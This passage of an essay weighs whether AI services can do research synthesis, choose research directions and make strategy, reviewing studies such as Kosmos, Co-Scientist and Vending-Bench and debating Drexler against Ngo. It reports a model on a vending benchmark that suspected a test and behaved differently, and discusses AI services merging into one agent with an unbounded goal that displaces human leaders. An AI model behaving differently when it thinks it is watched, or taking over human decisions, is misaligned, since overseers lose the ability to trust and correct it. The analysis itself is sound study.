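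A regional planner would probably face worse barriers. Pipe surveys, land records and old court files are often not on the open web, and a service may not detect that they are missing.

### Stating them correctly

Al Kalbani and colleagues then gave three tools all 102 articles and asked each to build a database with one row and a supporting quotation per article. Codex and Claude Code together supplied 201 quotations, and a script found every one word for word in the cited article. NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads, altered the wording of seven of its 101 quotations.

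The tools were much worse at judging how an article used the phrase. All three correctly classed the 18 articles that discuss the plume at length. But of the 84 that mention it only in passing, Claude Code classed 40% as substantial discussions, NotebookLM 77% and Codex 79%. A reader who relied on those databases would greatly overestimate how thoroughly the subject has been studied.

### Kosmos and the step to a conclusion

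Kosmos, a system built by the company Edison Scientific, allows a more direct comparison between reporting evidence and interpreting it. According to Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues in *Kosmos* (2025), a scientist gives the system a dataset and a broad objective, and it works for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it runs up to ten tasks, some analysing the data and others searching the literature. It adds summaries of the results to a shared record, which it uses to choose the next tasks. (They call this record a world model, but it stores findings and isn't a world model in the usual sense.) In an average run, the system reads 1,500 papers, writes 42,000 lines of code and produces three or four reports.

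The researchers asked independent scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. The published percentages fit the counts in the last column.

| Kind of statement | What the scientist checked | Accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Whether a fresh analysis gave the same result | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | Whether published work supports it | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | Whether it follows from the findings in the report | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
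| All | | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Nineteen statements is a small sample. If synthesis were as reliable as the rest, a gap this wide would turn up by chance about 2% of the time, and the true probability is somewhat higher because the statements came from only three reports.

The scientists had to judge each synthesis statement by assuming that the findings behind it were correct and assessing only the inference, so errors in the data or the reading can't explain the low figure of 57.9%. If errors are independent, the rates can therefore be multiplied, and a conclusion that rests on one data statement and one literature statement will have sound premises and a sound inference about 41% of the time (0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579).

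One rejected inference concerned mice whose brains the experimenters had protected by cooling. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of a group of membrane fats in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm. Kosmos concluded that the brain was remodelling its membranes to cope with cold. The evaluator pointed out that untreated mice, at 30.6%, fell between the two groups and did not differ significantly from either, and that such a small change might not affect the membranes. The context supplied with the statement included all the figures needed to see this.

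Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They also report that evaluators found its claims too strong.

Kosmos can nevertheless make a good inference of Swanson's kind. In data from ageing mice, it found that a vulnerable type of neuron made less of several proteins called flippases. Earlier research had shown that cells lacking these proteins can display a fat on their surface that prompts the brain's immune cells to remove them. Kosmos proposed that this was why the neurons were vulnerable, then checked the immune cells and found that they had become more active in the way this explanation predicts. The researchers later found the same pattern, though weaker, in another group's data. Unlike Swanson's method, Kosmos could test its proposed link before reporting it.

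An outside audit, *When AI Does Science* (2025), found less consistent results when it checked three hypotheses that Kosmos produced in radiation biology. One, about a gene that few researchers associate with radiation, held up well, while another was indistinguishable from noise.

### Co-Scientist in the laboratory

Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses for people to test. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system generates ideas from the literature, criticises them, and compares them in a tournament of simulated debates. It then refines the winners and repeats the process. A scientist states the goal at the start and can intervene at any point.

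Researchers tested some of the system's proposals in the laboratory. For acute myeloid leukaemia, the system searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs. Oncologists chose five of its 30 best candidates, and three of these inhibited leukaemia cells. Those three already had some supporting evidence, so the researchers next asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease. Experts selected three, and one of them, KIRA6, inhibited leukaemia cells.

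Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that KIRA6 halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at 10 nanomolar, while a non-leukaemia line needed 180 nanomolar for the same effect. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to halve their growth would do more harm to the non-leukaemia cells. The drug therefore looks selective for one subtype at most. Gottweis and colleagues describe these experiments as a first check and warn that success in a dish doesn't guarantee success in patients.

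Drug combinations are a better test of integration because the drugs' effects depend on one another. Of seven combinations the system proposed, five worked better than the same drugs used separately in one cell line, three did in another, and only two did in both.

The system also made connections between diseases. When asked about liver scarring, it suggested three targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in miniature lab-grown livers. One of these drugs was vorinostat, which regulators had already approved for a cancer. In another test, a team asked how certain pieces of DNA spread between very different bacteria, a question the team had already answered but not published. The system's top-ranked idea matched the team's finding that the DNA uses the tails of many different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The test shows that the system could reach a correct conclusion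 from published work, but the team had already picked out a question worth asking.

These results are encouraging, but it's hard to say how much the system contributed to them. People chose which proposals to test, and the success rates mean little unless we know how often drugs that oncologists picked unaided would pass the same tests. The system's own ranking has weak support. Experts ranked its answers against those of three ordinary models on 11 problems, and its average rank was 2.36, compared with the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

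### What the 2026 benchmarks measure

Al Kalbani and colleagues ran the study closest to a commissioned synthesis with expert grading. Each of the three tools wrote a review of the 102 articles on ten themes. Two storm specialists scored the reviews from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool wrote each one. Reviewer A had led the original human review, and Reviewer B had no part in it.

| Tool | A: truthfulness | A: insight | B: truthfulness | B: insight |
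|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

Both reviewers rated every tool higher for truthfulness than for insight, but they agreed on little else. They gave the same score only 24% of the time, and Reviewer A rated Claude Code's review far above the others while Reviewer B saw little difference. The prompt may also have lowered the insight scores, because it heavily penalised unsupported statements and contained no instruction to interpret the findings, so summarising was the safer approach.

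The tools did better at identifying gaps in the literature. Codex and Claude Code proposed research similar to what the human review had recommended, such as tracing where the air came from across many storms and studying plumes that produced no storm.

Other benchmarks cover more subjects but rely less on expert graders. In DeepWeb-Bench, domain experts wrote 100 tasks on particular industries, each asking for eight figures about eight companies or similar entities. A language model graded the answers, and a human check of 200 answers agreed well with its grades. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, scored 33.37%. *DRBench Pro* (2026) tested 16 research agents on 144 questions in 24 domains and measured the breadth and depth of relevant knowledge in each report. The best agent scored 57.04%. Its designers generated the grading criteria automatically from Wikipedia, so the scores measure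 coverage of known facts rather than the quality of new conclusions.

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) tests reports closer to what a water authority would buy. Former management consultants grade the reports on five criteria, and automatic checks catch errors on points that have a definite answer. But only one person grades each report, and the storm specialists' disagreements suggest that a single expert's score is a rough measure.

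### Missing knowledge, lost context or poor judgement?

Xie and colleagues had two people sort 500 wrong answers from DeepWeb-Bench by cause.

| What went wrong | Four strongest models | Other five |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a precise figure where the evidence supported none, or only a range | 22% | 38% |
| Combined the right inputs incorrectly | 31% | 24% |
| Chose between sources without saying so | 18% | 14% |
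| Drifted from the scope of the question | 15% | 12% |
| Failed to find an available source | 14% | 12% |

They conclude that finding sources is no longer the bottleneck, but their scores support this less clearly than the table does. The systems averaged 32.83% on questions that only required looking up a published figure, compared with 26% to 28% on the harder kinds, so even simple lookups usually went wrong. The time limit may be part of the reason, because the systems had 30 minutes for 64 answers, which is under half a minute each.

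Drawing conclusions is probably still the weakest step. Kosmos was least accurate at it, and the storm specialists rated every tool lower on insight than on truthfulness. Searching can look just as bad when a service has no library access, but an operator can fix much of that by giving it a login.

Some of the errors look like lost context. In one DeepWeb-Bench question, GPT-5.5 had to calculate the carmaker BYD's gross profit per vehicle. It found the right profit margin, 20.2%, but applied it to the firm's total revenue of 777 billion yuan instead of the 602 billion from cars. That gives about 36,800 yuan per vehicle, while the correct figure is about 28,500. The information about which revenue the margin covered had been lost, much as a summary passed between two specialists can lose its assumptions. The storm reviews may have had the same problem, since 102 articles probably run to more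 than a million tokens and the tools are unlikely to have kept them all in context.

The rejected Kosmos inferences look like poor judgement, specifically overstating what the evidence supports. Lost context doesn't explain them, because the evaluators could see the problem from the supplied findings alone. The same fault appears in the tools that mistook passing mentions for discussions and the models that invented precise figures. In the storm reviews, all three tools described more agreement among researchers than the articles showed. One claimed "absolute consensus", although the prompt had forbidden claiming consensus that the sources didn't demonstrate.

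Of the two objections to the services model, the indivisibility objection has some support here, because putting all the material into one system could prevent errors like the BYD one. That wouldn't obviously prevent overstatement, and neither would lasting goals. A system devoted to the region's water for decades could mistake a one-point difference for a real effect just as easily as one that stops on Friday. Mitchener and colleagues suggest training Kosmos to share the "scientific taste" of experts, which would change its judgement without extending its goals.

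Until services improve, clients have to spend time checking the conclusions. Each discovery in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims, and roughly five would be wrong at the measured error rate. Al Kalbani and colleagues recommend asking for a database of quotations along with the written review, so that a script can check the quotations and experts can concentrate on the reasoning. This division of labour works for storms, where one person can know the whole subject. In the water plan, the hydrologist and the lawyer could each confirm the findings from their own field, but the inference that joins them would fall outside both fields.

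## Can choosing what to research be handed to a service?

In all of those tests, a person chose the question. Scientists gave Kosmos its objectives and Co-Scientist its goals. Choosing the question is harder to hand to a service, because a client who could say exactly which question it wanted would already have chosen it.

Suppose the region's water authority has a research fund. The authority could map the groundwater, develop a cheaper membrane for desalination, test sensors that find leaks, or study how households respond to higher bills. Spending the fund well involves four jobs: generating ideas, predicting which will work, dividing the money (and redividing it as results come in), and deciding what matters, such as whether saving farms is worth as much as keeping bills low.

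### One role among many

In his 2019 report, Drexler discusses this kind of choice in a section on biomedical research. He responds to an example from Soares, who imagined people telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer. The system might steal resources or kidnap test subjects, because nothing in the goal rules that out.

Drexler replies by sorting the roles into scientific research, clinical practice, research direction and oversight. Research direction covers resource allocation, project management, and the competitors and reviewers who criticise proposals. Oversight belongs to citizens' groups, regulators and legislatures. He expects AI systems to automate the full range of technical and managerial tasks, but says that investing resources, experimenting on living subjects and treating patients call for strong human oversight. Laws and institutional rules usually require that oversight,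 so he counts it as part of the task. AI systems would support it by describing each proposal in terms of its likely consequences for people.

This is a good answer to the kidnapping example, since no single system is told to cure cancer by any means it likes. It does less to show that directing research is a bounded task. Three of the jobs can fairly easily be written as bounded tasks. A service can take a field and return a list of ideas, or take a proposal and return a probability that it will succeed. Given those probabilities and a statement of what the client values, dividing the money is mostly calculation.

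Deciding what matters is the part of choosing research that is hard to hand to a service. An experiment can show that the leak sensors don't work, but not that the authority gave farms too little weight. A service could use the kind of approval model Drexler describes to predict what the council would say about farms, but the prediction would still have to be judged against what the council would actually say.

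### Ideas that look better than they are

Language models are already good at producing research ideas that experts like. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si and colleagues (2024) recruited over 100 natural language processing researchers to write ideas and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. The reviewers judged the models' ideas more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

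The next study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), had researchers turn 43 ideas into finished projects, which reviewers then rated again. The scores after execution below are the published starting scores plus the published changes.

| What reviewers rated | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, after execution | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, after execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
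| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

AI ideas were ahead on every measure as proposals but behind on every measure once the projects were finished. Their larger fall is statistically clear even with 43 projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that Si and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to reviewers having to speculate about results when they judge a proposal, whereas they can see the results of a finished project. Si and colleagues concluded that changes researchers made along the way explain only a small part of it. For example, six of the AI ideas had proposed an evaluation by people, but the projects used an automatic one instead.

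The models behind these ideas are now old, and newer ones may propose better research. The result about the expert reviewers is more lasting. Rating a proposal's effectiveness means predicting how an experiment will turn out, and the reviewers' predictions were right on average for human ideas but nearly two points too high for AI ideas.

### Choosing from a longer list

A service that can generate thousands of ideas needs good predictions more than a person with ten ideas does. Suppose each idea has a true value and a predicted value, both normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let ρ be the correlation between them. If the service picks the idea with the highest prediction out of *n*, the average true value of its choice is ρ*m*(*n*), where *m*(*n*) is the average value of the largest of *n* draws from that distribution.

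| Ideas generated | Predicted value of the chosen idea | True value if ρ = 0.3 | True value if ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.27 |

Choosing from a thousand ideas with poor predictions gives a slightly worse result than choosing from ten with good ones. With poor predictions, the chosen idea also falls further short of its prediction as the list grows, by about 1.1 with ten ideas and about 2.3 with a thousand. A forecaster who knew ρ could scale the predictions down, but would still choose the same idea. If the AI system in Si and colleagues' study kept the ideas that looked most promising, this effect may account for some of their fall.

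Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at predicting which step in a project will pay off. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a test based on 129 moments from early 2026 when a company researcher, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, took a detour. Anthropic showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

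Anthropic warns that this test doesn't compare people and models on equal terms, because Anthropic picked moments when the person's choice had room for improvement. The bias is probably large, since almost any sensible alternative has a good chance of looking better than a known wrong turn. The 51% may therefore mean that Opus 4.5 was well behind the researchers overall. The improvement between models is more informative, though with 129 cases each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points. The test also covers only the next step in a session, a much smaller decision than what to study for a year.

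### Six days on an open question

The best test of several of these jobs together is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a certain kind of model's input no longer resembles its training data. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 each question, along with six days, $3,000 of model usage, further credit for computing and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded what the agents wrote.

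Both authors rejected the agents' papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale where 6 is a strong accept. The agents did better at some parts of the work than others. They did all the engineering themselves, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, although most of the study's collaborators had predicted that errors would trap them in a loop. The authors were also impressed by the literature reviews, and noted that the agents' starting hypotheses resembled their own early approaches.

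The agents had trouble deciding which hypotheses deserved more work. In the personas project, the agent planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods. After seeing some positive results from one, it dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data, and when they failed, it concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

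Both agents began with their most ambitious idea and judged it on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. If a small test would detect a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that drops an idea after one failed test will drop 70% of the good ones. If it dropped an idea only after three independent tests failed, it would lose about a third of them. Both agents could have run the extra tests, since each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

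Each agent could also send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance over fifteen rounds. The reviewer mentioned many of the faults that the human experts later considered fatal, but mixed them in with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of reconsidering the approach.

The agents gave up with hours left and a draft that their own reviewer rated a weak reject. Their goal hadn't expired, so a commitment to the question that lasted beyond the deadline would have made no difference. Better judgement about when a question is settled would have helped, and so would a better sense of what they could still do with the remaining time and money.

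Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. The AI had six days, much less than the months the authors had. A further run on one of the questions, with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software, produced nearly all the same failures. Newer models have come out since, and the researchers plan to test some of them. People also made the largest decision in the experiment, because the authors chose the question.

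### What the laboratories measure

AI companies report that models now do much of their research work, but judging by the companies' own figures, people still seem to choose the direction. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

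OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. It could still account for a large share of their influence, since a decision to cancel a project can fit into one sentence while the code for it fills thousands of lines.

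Anthropic published its measure, the R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index rates tasks from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls Claude "leading", the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

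Under this definition, somebody still tells Claude what to work on through the high-level prompt. To reach AL5, a system would have to identify the problem itself, which Anthropic says Claude hasn't done in any area it measured. So the rise to 26% shows Claude taking over more of the work of carrying out research, but the index gives no sign that it has taken over choosing what to research. The company built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced.

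METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since spent 11 weeks investigating inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It found that human researchers remained in control and that much of the gain came from using models as assistants, but it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

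This is better evidence than a company's own account, but readers can't check most of it. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help others go faster. He said one of METR's conclusions was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

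Together, these accounts suggest that research can speed up a great deal without anyone handing over its direction. Anthropic's AI risk policy sets a threshold at AI roughly doubling the pace of progress, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's findings that the company has already crossed it.

Keeping people in charge may hold projects back more as the rest of the work gets faster. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports Anthropic's finding that its agents spend about 80% of session time waiting for human input. Some of that wait is for routine approvals, which have little to do with choosing directions. But Gwern's point about Amdahl's law applies here too. If choosing directions takes 5% of the work on a project, speeding up the rest can make the project at most 20 times faster. A company that wants to go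 faster than that has a reason to automate the choice of directions.

### Skill, feedback or values?

People might still be choosing research directions because models lack the skill, because developers have no good feedback to train them on, or because the choice depends on what people value. The evidence suggests that the reason varies by job.

Models seem to have enough ideas now, but they still seem to lack the skill of predicting which ones will work and deciding when to drop one. The most likely reason is a lack of feedback. Claude agents do very well where a score exists. Anthropic gave them an open problem about whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and scored them on a fixed scale from the weak supervisor's own performance up to that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of that gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in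 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which came from the same company a few months later, had no such scale and went badly wrong.

They point out that developers could use a reviewer that reliably judges research to train models to do research. It is unclear whether current AI reviewers are that good. The AI reviewers rejected both bad papers, but they might have rejected good ones too.

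Human reviewers aren't an ideal source of training data either. NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A rerun would have rejected about half the papers that one committee accepted. This random disagreement averages out over thousands of papers. Experts' tendency to overrate AI ideas is a more serious problem because it is a consistent bias, and a model trained on their first impressions would learn to write proposals that impress them. Training on finished projects avoids this, but they are slow and expensive to complete, and they provide no data on proposals that nobody funded.

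For this reason, AI companies will probably automate the small choices first. They have records of huge numbers of experiments that took hours, each with a result. Anthropic suggests that "research taste" may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, and this seems plausible for decisions of that size. The region's water authority has far fewer results to learn from. It might fund one membrane programme in a decade, and would never find out what the groundwater map could have shown.

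Even with perfect forecasts, the authority would still have to weigh cheap water for the towns against the survival of the farms when choosing among plans. It can't always do this in advance, because research sometimes shows people something they hadn't thought to care about, such as a fish that lives in only one stretch of the river. A service can then report the finding and stop, so that the authority can revise its instructions before commissioning the next stage.

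OpenAI's account includes an example of both kinds of decision. On 7 August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities, the company restricted work on it to more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power that researchers allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%, and increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop. A service could plausibly have moved the computing power to its next best use the same day. But deciding to restrict the work required a judgement about how much danger to accept, and the people outside the company who would bear some of that danger had no part in it.

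## Can strategic planning be handed to a service, and would the client keep control?

Strategic planning, like choosing what to research, provides little feedback. Whoever picks an organisation's strategy also controls much of what it does, so a service that planned well enough might end up controlling its client, even if each planning task ended on time.

### Plans that investors liked

*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) used ten business plans that entrepreneurs had sent to a European start-up accelerator, which had accepted five and rejected five. GPT-3.5 took each entrepreneur's description of the problem and wrote its own version of the rest of the plan. 250 people with investment experience each scored one version of every plan, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

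Evaluators rated the model's plans 0.14 standard deviations higher on average than the plans submitted to the accelerator. All of that advantage came from the comparison with rejected plans, where the model's versions scored 0.29 higher. The model's plans scored about the same as the accepted ones. In a second study, GPT-3.5 scored 138 entries to a start-up competition, and its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the investor judges' average scores.

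Both studies measure what investors think of a plan, not how well the business would have done. Expert reviewers greatly overrated AI research proposals until they saw the finished projects, and investors could easily make the same mistake. The entrepreneurs had already chosen the problem, which may be the most important strategic choice a new firm makes.

### Forecasting thirty live ventures

Forecasts are easier to check. In a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) picked 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Twenty models, 346 managers and three investors with MBAs predicted which projects would raise the most. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have read about the outcome.

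| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five projects' money found by its own top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |

The gap between the best model and the best investor could be luck (p = 0.063), especially since the model was the best of 20 and the investor the best of only three. However, several other models also scored above 0.60. The models that did well tended to do well again in a second sample of 26 projects, though with slightly lower scores.

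The managers were poor at ranking the projects but good at spotting the few that mattered. The projects raised between $10 and about $482,000, so confusing two failures made no difference. Strategic choices often have similarly uneven payoffs, so a planner with a good average score could still miss the one valuable option.

Combining the best investor's ranking with the best model's gave a correlation of 0.67, which is worse than the model alone. Weighting the two equally might explain this, since it gives too much influence to the weaker forecaster. Let *r*₁ = 0.74 and *r*₂ = 0.45 be their correlations with the outcome, and *s* the correlation between their forecasts. Treating ranks as ordinary numbers, an equal mixture has a correlation of

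(*r*₁ + *r*₂)/√(2 + 2*s*)

with the outcome. This equals 0.67 if *s* is about 0.58, which is at the top of the range that Csaszar and colleagues report between investors and leading models. The best possible mixture has a correlation of

√[(*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2*r*₁*r*₂*s*)/(1 − *s*²)],

which is 0.74, the same as the model alone. So the investor had almost nothing to add, even with ideal weights. If *s* had been 0.2, an equally accurate investor would have raised the figure to 0.80. A person's advice is therefore most useful when it draws on something the model doesn't have.

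Models that scored well on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning, did better in the tournament, while those that scored well on tests of general knowledge or programming did not do noticeably better. Csaszar and colleagues take this to mean that foresight depends on connecting ideas from different fields. That would be encouraging for the region's planner, but the comparison covers only 19 models, and doing well on the exam also takes specialist knowledge.

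Kickstarter is also a favourable case for forecasting. The projects hardly affect one another, the results come soon, and forecasts don't change them. A water plan, by contrast, changes the behaviour of the people it makes predictions about.

### Four executives who disagree

Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, test a problem closer to that of the five specialists. A model plays a chief executive who must move money between a company's units. The heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing each know something the others don't, and each gives advice that makes sense alone but conflicts with the rest. The model returns a plan that states which units give up money, which receive it, how much moves, and why. A program scores the plan against fixed limits and against ranges the designers consider acceptable.

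| What the program scores | Average for five models |
|---|---|
| Whether the plan obeys the limits | 86 |
| Whether it weighs all four advisers | 74 |
| Whether it takes account of earlier rounds | 68 |
| Whether its boldness suits the company's situation | 64 |

The models' typical faults were following a single adviser, choosing cautious options when the situation was unclear, and ignoring their own earlier decisions. Models that engaged more with the conflicting advice tended to make less decisive plans.

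These scores are weak evidence about the best current systems, because the five models were small or old and each attempted each of the 13 scenarios only once. One model, Qwen-Plus, scored 60 on the easy scenarios and 87 on the hardest, which suggests a lot of noise. The designers' ranges also reflect a view of good management that a successful chief executive might not share. Still, the order of the scores fits the results for research reports and research projects, where the systems were better at assembling material than at judging how much could be concluded from it.

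### A year of running a vending machine

A strategy also has to work in dealings with suppliers and customers. In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine over a long period, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Each job was simple, but every model had runs that went wrong. Some models misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and some went into loops of irrelevant behaviour from which they rarely recovered.

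The failures had no clear connection to when the model's context filled up, so more memory probably wouldn't have prevented them. Shorter runs might have limited the damage. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of going off course each month and never recovers once it does. In a continuous year-long run, it would lose about 1.5 months of useful work on average. If a fresh run took over every month, the average loss over the year would be about a quarter of a month. This assumes that each fresh run inherits accurate records, which a failed run might have spoiled.

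The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model one simulated year and scores it on its final bank balance. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of about $15,500 after starting with $500. Epoch AI's page on the test, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. If that estimate is right, the best model earns about a quarter of what a strong human strategy could.

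Newer models don't always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, about $2,000 less than Opus 5, while GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428.

Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in a simulated year of running a vending machine, partly because it suspected a test, according to 新智元's November report in Chinese, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model remembered details from the benchmark's paper, such as how the simulation sets the demand for each product. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. A region that chose its planner by simulated results would face the same problem, since a planner that recognises a simulation may plan differently for a real reservoir.

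The models can therefore write a plausible strategy and, in at least one setting, forecast better than experienced people. They are worse at deciding how bold to be and at carrying a plan through a year of surprises. None of these tests required a goal that lasted beyond the assignment. The vending machine test came closest, but its job ended with the simulated year.

### Drexler's case that leaders will stay in charge

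In the 2019 report, published by the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler argues that leaders would have little reason to give up control even if a service overcame its remaining weaknesses and planned better than anyone on the council. He distinguishes strategic decisions from tactical ones such as missile defence or high-speed trading, where keeping a person in the loop means losing, so competition favours direct control by AI. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, less urgency and more ambiguous criteria, so leaders can choose among the service's options themselves.

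Drexler adds that adopting a long-term strategy doesn't commit anyone for long, because people normally revise strategies as circumstances change. He thinks events will rarely require leaders to change strategy faster than humans can, especially if they have had excellent advice beforehand. As AI takes over higher-level decisions, the risks of giving up control grow while the benefits shrink until they are slight.

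The harm from a slow decision depends on how quickly a strategy loses its value. If the advantage of a new strategy over the old course halves every *h* months and leaders take *t* months to choose, they keep a share 2^(−*t*/*h*) of that advantage. The figures below are invented to illustrate how widely this loss can vary.

| Decision | Advantage halves every | Time to choose | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
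| A trade | 1 second | 10 seconds | 0.1% |
| The region's water plan | 10 years | 6 months | 97% |
| A firm with slow rivals | 2 years | 3 months | 92% |
| The same firm, after its rivals start using AI planners | 2 months | 3 months | 35% |

The water plan fits Drexler's argument very well. The firm fits it only while its rivals are slow, because their speed determines how long its advantage lasts. If they let AI systems revise strategy every week, waiting for a quarterly board meeting puts the firm at a disadvantage, even though its own decisions haven't changed. Drexler would reply that leaders under pressure can choose quickly from good options, or approve in advance a strategy that allows fast responses. Both would work, but the leaders would decide less themselves.

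### The redundant chief executive

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo accepts for the sake of argument that the first superintelligent AI will be a collection of services, but argues that it will still come to resemble a single agent. In his example, a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's strategic advice or on how another carries it out, so the company has no reason to keep the executive. He expects the separate systems to merge into one that both decides and acts, perhaps with the goal "maximise shareholder value", which has no end date or upper limit. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

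Drexler's prediction is about whether leaders will want to give up their authority, and Ngo's is about whether others will let them keep it, so they can both be right. Drexler makes an exception for leaders who lose the trust of more powerful people, which covers a chief executive dismissed by a board. The board might face the same pressure from shareholders. The pressure would stop at people who have nobody above them or whose job isn't to be right.

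When only accuracy matters, the tournament suggests how Ngo's argument could succeed. If the best investor and the best model made independent errors, their choices would differ on about 40% of the pairs of projects, and the model's choice would be right in about 65% of those cases. If the investor always overruled the model, accuracy would fall from 79% to 67%. An owner who saw those figures would probably want the model overruled less often. Overruling makes sense only when the executive has information that the model lacks, such as that a key supplier is about to leave.

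The council's choice between farms and cheap water, by contrast, depends on what people value, so the planner has no better answer than the council's. Ngo's argument therefore seems strong for a company whose owners agree on a single measure of success, but much weaker for a government.

The council would still have to choose for itself, though. If it always accepts the planner's top-ranked option, it keeps its formal power but adds nothing to the decision, and someone will eventually suggest ending its meetings.

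### What people do with advice

Field evidence on this is thin, but there has been one large trial. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya that gave a randomly chosen group access to an AI adviser and compared revenues and profits. According to the working paper's abstract, the trial lasted five months. A later account from the HBS AI Institute gives the number of participants as over 300, so the sample size may differ between versions.

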